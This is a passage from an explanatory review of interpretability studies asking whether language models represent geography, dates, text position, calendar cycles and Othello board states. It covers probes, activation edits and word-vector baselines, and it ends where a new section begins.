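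In another test, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole types of entry, such as natural landmarks, to find out whether the model has one set of coordinates for cities and another for lakes. The error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the same directions in the activations seem to encode location for most types. The error for songs, films and books rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271.

### Neurons for space and time

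To find out whether the model uses the information that the probes extract, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found some that tracked location or date fairly well by themselves, for every type of entry in the datasets. These neurons came from ordinary next-word training, so the probe did not create their sensitivity to location or date.

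One such neuron, in the 7-billion-weight model, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts that each named a famous work and its creator and ended "was written in 19". They then fixed the neuron at a series of values. This changed the decade the model predicted for the song, the film and the book they tried.

They also set neurons to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, many of these passages were sentences that should end in "Europe", such as one about Mount Etna being among the tallest active volcanoes there. For another space neuron, most were codes for tropical climates. For the two time neurons, most were titles of songs and albums.

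The experiment with fixed values is good evidence that this neuron affects the dates the model writes, but it doesn't show that the model can use a timeline to work out, for example, whether two people could have met. The climate codes are a reason for caution, because a neuron can track latitude just by tracking how hot places are. Place names also carry hints about population and wealth, as *More than Correlation* (2023) points out. Gurnee and Tegmark raised and lowered a time neuron's activation but only switched space neurons off, so their experiments don't show whether moving Lyon north in the model's representation would change its answers to match.

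### The same tests with word vectors

Barenholtz reran the tests on world places and historical figures using static word embeddings instead of model activations, with the same split between training and test data. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and got an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embeddings. With activations from the smallest Llama-2 model, he got 0.87 and 0.78, close to the published figures.

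He also checked which cues to location the word vectors might contain. The names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising". Those farther west are closer to the names of American universities, and those farther south are closer to words like "dengue". A weighted sum of many such similarities roughly locates a place, though none of these words gives a coordinate by itself.

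Averaged word vectors don't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. Each article's vector is based on the words around links to it and on the other articles it has links with. The next table compares the two kinds of vector on the places and people that have an article vector. The word vectors in the first row are from GloVe, a widely used set.

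| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
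| Llama-2, 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

By R-squared, the article vectors match Pythia on places and nearly match Llama-2 on people. The comparison slightly favors the vectors because they are already matched to the right Paris, while a language model has to work out which Paris is meant from the name alone. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets' places. Barenholtz presents them as proof that associations can be enough to produce such scores, rather than as a fair comparison with a language model.

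He argues that most of Llama-2's remaining advantage comes from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. The predictor given only the true country scores 0.96, higher than every model in the table. When he replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that place's country, R-squared rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude, so the probe's information about positions within countries added more error than it removed. For people, knowing the century gives an R-squared of almost exactly 1, since the dates span nearly 2,800 years. Within a century, the correlation between predicted and true years was at most 0.14 for anything he tested.

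### Evidence of a finer map

The median errors separate the language models from the article vectors more clearly than the R-squared scores do. Llama-2's median error is 758 kilometres, about the distance from London to Zurich, while the article vectors' is 2,448 kilometres, nearly the distance from London to Moscow. Even Pythia, whose R-squared is no better than the article vectors', has half their median error. This is possible because R-squared depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent count for more than hundreds put slightly in the wrong spot. Much of the improvement may come from picking the right country more often, but the difference is too large to call the results a "match".

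Barenholtz's most interesting result is also evidence that language models contain a map of places. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe could no longer predict where in the world a place was, but within countries, the correlation between its predictions and true positions rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. This is probably because an ordinary probe mostly fits the differences between countries, which are far larger than those within them.

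He then also removed the part of the activations that the static word vectors could predict. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, whereas removing an equally large random part left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So the word vectors contain some of this ordering, but Llama-2 contains a good deal more. For people, the same procedure left almost no ordering within centuries. The correlation was 0.13 after he removed the century, and 0.03 after he also removed what the word vectors could predict.

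Labels might still explain the ordering within countries, if the model has a label for each province or region. Researchers could check by fitting the new probe on some countries and testing whether it can tell north from south in others, particularly across the equator. If the probe had learned a direction in Norway that tracked climate, it would reverse north and south in Brazil. Neither Barenholtz nor Gurnee and Tegmark report such a test.

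Barenholtz did hold out entire continents, and every probe predicted the missing continent's coordinates worse than a constant guess at the average would have, with R-squared scores between −0.94 and −0.03. With the Americas missing, the typical error in longitude was over 140 degrees, even for Llama-2. This is a very hard test, because a linear probe that has seen only the other continents must extrapolate across an ocean, and longitude jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific. Still, if Llama-2 has a single map of the world, a linear probe trained on part of it does not accurately predict the rest.

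The language models did somewhat better at time. Barenholtz split the historical figures into five periods and tested a probe on each period after training it on the other four. The R-squared scores were 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2, but below zero for all the static vectors. When the held-out period was 1600 to 1814, Llama-2's typical error was 97 years, compared with 183 for averaged word vectors. This suggests that the language models contain a coarse timeline that extends to periods the probe wasn't trained on.

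Barenholtz's comparison did not repeat the tests that leave out one country or one type of entry, or use the other four datasets or the 70-billion-weight model. More importantly, static vectors produce no behaviour, so they offer no alternative explanation of why changing one neuron changes the decade Llama-2 writes.

Learning from word associations also does not rule out having a map. A person who knew the world only from newspapers would have nothing else to learn from, and could still draw one. People's own mental maps are partly sorted by region too. Louwerse and Zwaan describe an earlier experiment in which people misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, is farther west than San Diego, California. Reno is farther west, but people seem to reason from the states to the cities, and Nevada as a whole lies east of California. A map differs from a set of labels in how the information is organised,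 and the results on missing regions and on order within countries are better evidence of that organisation than the overall score.

### Objects in a described scene

World geography is a difficult case because models' training text contains so much about it. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used invented scenes instead. Their sentences, such as "The cup is above the table", combined 61 objects with six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. They mainly studied a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion weights.

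Probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but this alone is weak evidence that the model represents space, since the sentence contains the word "above". Tehenan and colleagues focused on the geometry of the activations. If the model represents a space, "above" and "below" should correspond to opposite directions, and "above and to the right" should be roughly the sum of two directions. They found both patterns, but only after reducing the activations to the few dimensions in which the relations differed most. In those dimensions, "in front" and "behind" were within 6 degrees of being opposite. In the full activations they were about 84 degrees from opposite, close to the 90 degrees expected of unrelated directions.

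The reduction can create much of this neatness. Suppose six directions of equal length form three pairs, with the pairs at right angles to each other and the two members of each pair just over 90 degrees apart. The six directions vary most along the three differences between paired members. If the reduction keeps only those three dimensions, each pair looks exactly opposite. "Left" and "right" are more convincing because they were within about 15 degrees of exact opposites even in the full activations.

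Tehenan and colleagues also added the direction for a relation to the activations just before the model answered a question about where the object was, then checked whether the answer contained that relation. It did in 74 per cent of 600 trials. The success rate was 100 per cent for "above", "below" and "left", 79 per cent for "right", 62 per cent for "in front", and only 5 per cent for "behind".

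So the directions affect the answer, at least for some relations. But adding a direction could pass this test just by making the model more likely to write "above", without moving anything in an imagined scene. A stronger test would be to move the cup and then ask about something that follows from its new position, such as whether it is now higher than a lamp mentioned earlier. Tehenan and colleagues say that they did not study movement or whether objects persist.

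### Commercial and newer models

Outside researchers usually can't see the activations of commercial models. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, got around this by using embedding models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for use in search. They trained no probe. To make an axis for time, they took a few early texts and a few late ones and subtracted the sum of one group's vectors from the sum of the other's:

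d = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)

where pₖ and qₖ are the vectors of the k-th pair of texts, one from each end of the period. They then ranked the remaining texts by how closely their vectors pointed along d. With so few examples, this method has much less room than a probe to memorise where each group belongs.

Feuerstein and colleagues found that language models could order American presidents' State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 quite well along an axis defined by a few pairs of speeches. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With three pairs of speeches defining the axis, one Voyage model scored 0.79, so it put about nine pairs in ten in the right order. An older OpenAI model scored 0.59. For famous places, a Google model scored 0.62 on latitude and 0.80 on longitude, with only two pairs defining each axis. The Statue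 of Liberty ended up far from New York, perhaps because it has so many replicas or because its name consists of common words.

In news articles from 2020 to 2025, the time axis could order dates between the examples used to build it, but it was unreliable for dates before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects gradual changes in what people write about rather than a universal axis of time. This fits Barenholtz's view well, though the team did not test static word vectors for comparison.

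They also tested whether the model represents longitude as a loop, as on a globe. They divided the world into three stretches, from Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, and fitted a separate axis to each. The model ordered cities well in the first and last stretches (0.79 and 0.85) and less well in the middle one (0.45). They take this as a hint that the model's longitude is circular. But because each axis was fitted separately, a model with three unconnected orderings could give the same result.

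None of these studies examines the internals of a flagship language model of 2026. Developers can run such tests, and Barenholtz discusses one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that test was for emotions. Gurnee and Tegmark's results give mixed guidance on what to expect. Going from 7 to 70 billion weights improved every score in their first table, most of all for New York City and the headlines, but the error for countries left out of the probe's training fell only from 0.170 to 0.164. Larger models may encode the locations of more places without having a map that extends any better to regions the probe wasn't trained on.

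### Kant's marks of spatial structure

Llama-2 partly meets the requirement of distance and direction. A probe places countries left out of its training in roughly the right direction. There is also some order within countries that country labels and static word vectors don't explain. For historical dates, the order is good across centuries but almost absent within them. This result concerns only the order of dates attached to names. Whether models represent elapsed time or the cycles of the calendar is a separate question.

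In a sense, any set of vectors satisfies Kant's claim that all places belong to one space, because one can always compute a distance between two vectors. Vectors built from 1990s newspapers gave a distance for every pair of American cities, including pairs that no journalist had mentioned together. A meaningful test also requires the distances to be right for places far apart, without relying on a probe trained on both regions. The shared directions for towns, lakes and buildings are encouraging, but probes fail on continents missing from their training data, so nobody has yet shown that a model represents the whole world in one space.

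## How do language models represent order, duration and calendar cycles?

For a language model, "time" can mean several things besides the year of death attached to a name, as a short story shows: "The village buried Anna on Friday. She had caught a fever on Monday, and by Wednesday she was dead." Each word has a position in the text, where "buried" comes before "fever". The events may have dates, such as a week in March 1911. They also have their own order and durations, with the fever coming first and lasting about two days. Weekdays also recur, so there is a Monday both before and after the Friday of the burial.

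To test whether a model tracks position in a text, researchers compare its activations with a count they can make from the text, such as the number of characters since the last line break. For dates, they fit probes to names and headlines or, as Feuerstein and colleagues did, rank texts along an axis from early to late. For calendar cycles, they examine how the activations for the weekday names are arranged and ask the model questions that require counting past Sunday. To test for the order and length of events, a researcher would have to keep the events the same and change how the text recounts them.

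### Position in the text

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text whose lines all break at about the same width. The model receives only numbers standing for words and pieces of words, so it can't see when a line is nearly full, as a person typing could. It has to add up the lengths of the words and pieces in the line, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

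A linear probe could predict the number of characters so far with an R-squared of 0.985, but the model stored the count along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. The researchers found this curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation in the averages. A single dimension would leave too little room to tell the counts apart, and giving each count its own dimension would require 150. The curve uses only a few dimensions, while giving neighbouring counts similar activations and keeping more distant ones easy to distinguish.

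The model uses this curve. Setting the curve's main dimensions to zero made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In one passage where the line had reached 42 characters, swapping in the average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. The model represents the width of the earlier lines on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, which are parts of the network that bring information from earlier words to the current one, rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the line is a particular distance from full. Several heads, each set to a different distance, together estimate how many characters remain. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it does this.

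Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for a representation of something closer to elapsed time. They wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences, and between two topics, a house and a field, every four. At the end of each sentence, they used probes to predict how many sentences had passed since the language last changed and since the topic last changed. Across ten models, the probes were right 84 to 96 per cent of the time for language and 40 to 53 per cent for topic, where guessing would get 33 per cent.

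To check whether both predictions relied on the same information, the researchers found, for each timer, the plane through the average activations for its three values. They then removed that plane from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Removing the language plane cut accuracy on the language timer from 90 to 43 per cent, while removing the topic plane left it at 89. Accuracy on the topic timer fell from 49 to 40 per cent without the topic plane and to 48 without the language plane. The two representations aren't completely separate, since the planes lie closer together than unrelated planes would and each holds some information about the other timer.

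It is less clear whether the models use these timers. Their probability of continuing in English or German depended on the document's place in its schedule. But across the ten models, shifting the language timer from one sentence to two had no more effect on the choice of language than an equally large shift of the topic timer. The language timer had the larger effect in five of the models.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

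Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A position on a circle takes two dimensions to describe, but training penalises an autoencoder for using many vectors at once, so it tends to learn many similar vectors for the circle, each covering a small part. The team therefore grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, one had the days of the week in order around a circle, another had the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. A larger model, Mistral 7B, also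 had circles for days and months.

A circle would be a convenient way to do calendar arithmetic. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day d at the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Neighbouring days are then about 51 degrees apart, Sunday and Monday included. To find the day n days later, one rotates the point by n times that angle, using the formula

cos(2π(d + n)/7) = cos(2πd/7) cos(2πn/7) − sin(2πd/7) sin(2πn/7)

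and a similar one for the sine. For two days after Monday, a turn of 103 degrees ends at Wednesday. For four days after Friday, the point passes Sunday and ends at Tuesday, with no extra step for starting a new week. Earlier researchers had found that small networks trained only on arithmetic of this kind work in much this way.

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about the same as guessing, even though it also has circular representations of weekdays and months.

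In the two larger models, they then fitted a probe that read a day's position on the circle from the activations at its name. They replaced that position with another day's and set all the other activations there to their average over the questions. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations for that word. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended on the angle. So the models use the circle to identify the day, but they might not compute the answer by rotating around it.

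### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B calculates months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating a circular representation of them. When asked what month is six months after August, it adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

Swapping activations between questions and watching how the answers changed showed where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. This happens in layer 18, at the last token of the question. A probe found no reliable circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two.

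The researchers then swapped activations between calendar questions and plain sums. When they copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. September can be the ninth month or, after a full year, the twenty-first, and the copied activations made the model write 9 in one case and 21 in the other, although both would be the same point on a circle of months. The model could get the sum right even when it got the month wrong. Copying activations into a sum from questions it had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, produced the right total 63 per cent of the time.

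The addition involves circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. The same 28 neurons do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues. The model may use the circle to identify the starting month, and a later step may turn that month into a number. This account also helps explain the model's mistakes. When the number of months or days to add was no more than one full cycle, most errors came on questions that ran past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. If the model added by rotating around the circle, those questions would be no harder than the rest.

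### Circles from word counts

If the model does not calculate with the circle of months, why does it have one? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words occur near each other. They start with static word embeddings, where the mathematics is simpler. Methods such as Word2Vec depend on a table with, roughly, the entries

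Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each word occurs. An entry is positive if the two words occur near each other more often than chance would predict. The embedding method in effect finds the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that change only by a scaling factor λ when multiplied by the table. Each word's coordinates are its entries in the leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's λ.

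Now suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January then goes with March as often as June goes with August, after allowing for how common each name is. Karkada and colleagues found that this describes Wikipedia well. Every entry is then C(i − j), where C is the same function for all months and the difference wraps round from December to January. Multiplying this table by a wave that rises and falls k times a year gives

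Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = Σₘ C(m) cos(2πk(i − m)/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12)

with λₖ = Σₘ C(m) cos(2πkm/12). The last step works because C is the same for m months ahead and m months back, so the sine terms that appear when one expands the cosine cancel out. The same wave comes back, multiplied by a number, and the same goes for a sine wave. The eigenvectors are therefore waves.

The wave with k = 0 is the same for every month and drops out when one subtracts the average. Since months occur together less and less the farther apart they are, the slowest remaining wave, k = 1, has the largest λ. The two leading coordinates of month i are then

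√(λ₁/6) · (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12))

which put the twelve months on a circle. The faster waves have smaller λ and add ripples. Years do not wrap round, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve. Places get a curved sheet, from which a linear probe can reconstruct latitude and longitude by adding up waves. This gives a mathematical reason to expect that word associations alone can produce respectable scores on a map probe.

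Karkada and colleagues then deleted from the Wikipedia table every entry for a pair of months. They left out May because the word has another meaning. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle and in the right order. Other words supplied the missing information, since "ski" often appears near "December" and "beach" near "August". Word counts can therefore relate two months even without a count for the pair, as they did for American cities in newspapers.

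*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and accounts for a sphere on which language models arrange celestial objects. These proofs concern word embeddings. The activations of large language models match the predicted shapes well, but nobody has derived those shapes from how such models train. A circle is also poor evidence that a model can use the calendar, as GPT-2's scores already suggested.

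### Between Monday and Tuesday

A week is continuous, so late Monday is nearly Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found a hint that Mistral 7B represents this: "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the activations for the seven days. When they moved the activations along this curve, the model's output also changed smoothly.

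Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the points between weekdays do not represent anything. Wurgaft and colleagues had changed activations in a late layer, which determine the output almost directly. Gupta and colleagues instead moved along the curve in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly on the way to the next.

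They also looked for anything represented between neighbouring weekdays on the circle. In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", the hour moved the weekday at most 6 degrees round the circle, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in the direction that separated late hours from early ones, which lay almost entirely outside the plane of the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents and uses the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

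When the text expressed uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle, so they did not fill the gaps between days either.

Weekdays may be an unusually poor test of continuity because they have only seven names. Gupta and colleagues also found that the staircase pattern came partly from the model's tendency to predict weekday names, though the pattern did not disappear when they excluded those names. A quantity with more values might behave differently, as the character count seems to.

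### How far apart two years seem

In *The Other Mind*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Li, Yao and colleagues asked twelve language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were testing whether the models follow the Weber–Fechner law, which says that for many quantities, people perceive equal differences as smaller when the quantity is larger. For example, one extra candle is obvious next to two but hard to notice next to fifty.

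For years, Li, Yao and colleagues measured the quantity from a reference year R. The distance between two years i and j on the same side of R is

d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

and for years on opposite sides one adds the two logarithms instead. With R = 2025, the distance from 2005 to 2015 is log 20 − log 10, or about 0.69, while the distance from 1615 to 1625 is only about 0.025. The recent decade counts for 28 times as much as the distant one.

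This formula predicted the ratings better than two alternatives in most of the models. One alternative used the logarithms of the years themselves, which worked best when the prompt described the same figures as numbers instead of years. The other counted the digit changes needed to turn one year into the other. It also had some success, so the ratings partly reflect how the years are written.

The researchers set the reference year, R, to 2025 themselves, although the paper describes it as one that larger models establish spontaneously. They did so because estimating R from the data generally gave results they couldn't interpret. They also estimated it separately by finding the stretch of years where neighbouring years seemed least alike. This gave a fairly clear answer in only five models, ranging from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. The evidence seems to support a reference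 point somewhere in the recent past, but it isn't consistent enough to establish a precise "now".

Some neurons followed the same pattern. In each open model, roughly 1 per cent of the neurons examined responded more strongly to "Year: 1-8-7-4" than to "Number: 1-8-7-4". In the larger models, the average activation of these neurons was lowest for years near the present and rose for years further in the past or future.

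Language models may compress distant years mostly because of what people write. Li, Yao and colleagues found that three commercial and open embedding models also crowd distant years together, future years most of all. People have written far more that distinguishes 2015 from 2005 than 2415 from 2405. A model could therefore compress distant years without representing how far they are from the present, and its reference year would be the one its training text covers in most detail.

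### A story told out of order

Suppose a model reads the story about Anna and then another version: "Anna caught a fever on Monday. By Wednesday she was dead, and on Friday the village buried her." If the model represents the order of the events and not just the order of the words, its activations should encode that the fever came before the burial in both versions.

None of the experiments described here tests for this. Claude's character count and the sentence timers track position in the text, so they would put the burial first in one version and last in the other. The weekday circle can't show which event came first, because on a circle Friday comes both before and after Monday. To order the events, a reader has to infer that all three days belong to one week and that "had caught" refers to something earlier. The distances between years would help with a story that gives the year of each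 event, but a model could order those events just by sorting the dates.

To test directly whether a model represents the order of events, researchers could train a probe on stories told in order to predict which of two events happened first, then try it on the same stories told backwards. A probe that had only learned which event the text mentions first would get nearly all the backward stories wrong. The events should have no usual order, because general knowledge is enough to guess that a fever came before a burial. A suitable backward story is "Before Anna painted the gate, she posted a letter." Researchers could then intervene on the model's internal representation to swap the order of the two events, and check whether the model also changes its answer about whether the gate was still unpainted when Anna posted the letter.

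A similar test would work for duration. "She slept for nine hours" takes five words, but a writer can spend two pages on the minute after she woke. A representation of duration should track the time described, not the length of the text. The timers that Zhang and Marin-Llobet found count sentences.

A model that passed these tests would still have had help that Kant's observer of the house and the ship did not. English has tenses and words like "before" and "after", and a model can learn from text how they indicate the order of events. A system would face Kant's problem only if its inputs lacked such words, as images from a moving camera do.

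## Do networks trained on games and simple worlds track the state of those worlds?

The written record of a board game is only a list of moves, with no tenses, no words like "before" and no description of the board. To know which moves are possible next, a reader has to work out where the pieces are. Researchers have trained small networks on such lists, and on the output of other simple artificial worlds, because these settings avoid two problems with language models. The researchers know the true state of the world at every step, so they can check a probe against it exactly. The training data also never describes that state, whereas a language model's training text may well include the latitude of Paris.

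Games can test only some of Kant's marks. A network has to keep track of pieces last mentioned many moves earlier and apply the rules by which they change. But it never has to distinguish the order of events from the order of its inputs, because the moves are listed in the order they were played.

### Othello from lists of moves

In the first of these experiments, in 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model learned to predict legal moves and seemed to track the board, but that Toshniwal's team did not look for a representation of the board inside it. Li and colleagues looked for one in a model trained on a simpler game, Othello.

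Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc, meaning that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change many squares, and a disc can change colour several times in a game.

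The network, Othello-GPT, was a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its weights started out random, so nothing in it indicated that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

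They then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes on the trained network were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 per cent on an untrained network. Adding one layer to the probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent on the trained network, but only to about 26 per cent on the untrained one. The extra layer could not work out the board by itself, so training the network must have contributed.

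To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations. If the probe read square E6 as white, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until it read E6 as black and the other squares as before. They made this change at the latest move and repeated it in every layer from the fourth onwards, since later layers would otherwise partly restore the old board. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the N moves the network now rated most likely and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

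They did the same with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. None of Othello-GPT's training games contained these boards, so it can't have learned from those games which moves are legal on them.

So the network keeps a record of discs that appeared only once in the list of moves, perhaps 30 moves earlier. This is close to what Kant's mark of lasting objects requires. Because discs never move in Othello, the game can't show whether the network represents one disc that lasts and changes colour, or only a square whose label changes.

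There is weaker evidence that the trained network arranges the squares in a space. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of the 64 probes as points and joined the points for neighbouring squares. The result resembled the board's grid, but the probes for the untrained network also produced a grid, though a jumbled one.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded from their probes that the network stored the board in an essentially non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could recover the board from the same network if they classified each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. These probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the non-linear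 probes for black and white.

A short calculation shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black if m × p = 1 and white if m × p = −1. A linear probe that reads m and p can only compute a weighted sum,

w₁m + w₂p + b

and call the disc black when the result is positive. Black discs occur when m and p are both 1 and when they are both −1. The sums for these two cases add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. White discs occur when m and p differ, and the sums for those two cases also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both. A linear probe for black and white can still tell occupied squares from empty ones, and if it then guessed the colours at random it would be right about 76 per cent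 of the time. In the tests by Nanda and colleagues, it was right 75 per cent of the time.

The new labels also made the network easier to edit. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues only had to add the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty". Some of the network's attention heads draw only on the current player's earlier moves and others only on the opponent's, which is further evidence that the network computes the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

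In hindsight the encoding is obvious, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players. A network that stores "mine" and "yours" can use the same computation on every turn, while one that stored black and white would need to check whose turn it was. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) calls this perspective egocentric, though only the ownership of the discs depends on the player, not the positions of the squares.

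Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against projecting their own categories onto a network. They give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe for distance would not fit that neuron exactly, even though the squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law. Some of the failed probes for latitude and longitude may also have missed a different encoding, but that possibility isn't evidence of a map. Nanda and colleagues were convincing because they identified the different encoding in their network and showed that editing it changed the network's moves.

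### Other networks and other rules

To test whether Othello-GPT was a special case, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text did not reduce this error rate, and it often made the results worse when the models were trained on fewer games.

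The models made errors in 2.8 to 6.2 per cent of cases when asked for two moves in a row. If they had processed their own first move like any other move in the game, the error rate should have stayed below about 0.2 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard take this as a sign that predicting the next move is too easy a test.

They also looked for a rotation that would align one model's activations with another's, and found similarities between 0.69 and 0.97. They regard this as stronger evidence than probes for a shared representation of the board. It seems to me weaker evidence than the edits, because two models' activations can be similar for reasons other than the board. The models they compared had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time.

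Editing has also worked in chess. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), researchers can read the board from the activations of networks trained on chess moves, and can change a network's next move by editing the board represented in its activations.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and one altered game. In one of the altered games, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player may place a disc next to any of their own. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards in the two games. The researchers fitted separate probes to positions from each game. The probes for ordinary Othello worked nearly as well for editing the network's representation of the altered game's board as the probes fitted to that game, so the network represents the boards of both games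 in much the same form.

In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03 before rotation and 0.98 after the best possible rotation, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. They then ran the network on games with the ordinary names and applied a single rotation to its activations partway through. The network then predicted the right moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly. What it had learned about the board therefore depended little on the squares' names.

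### One procedure or many local rules

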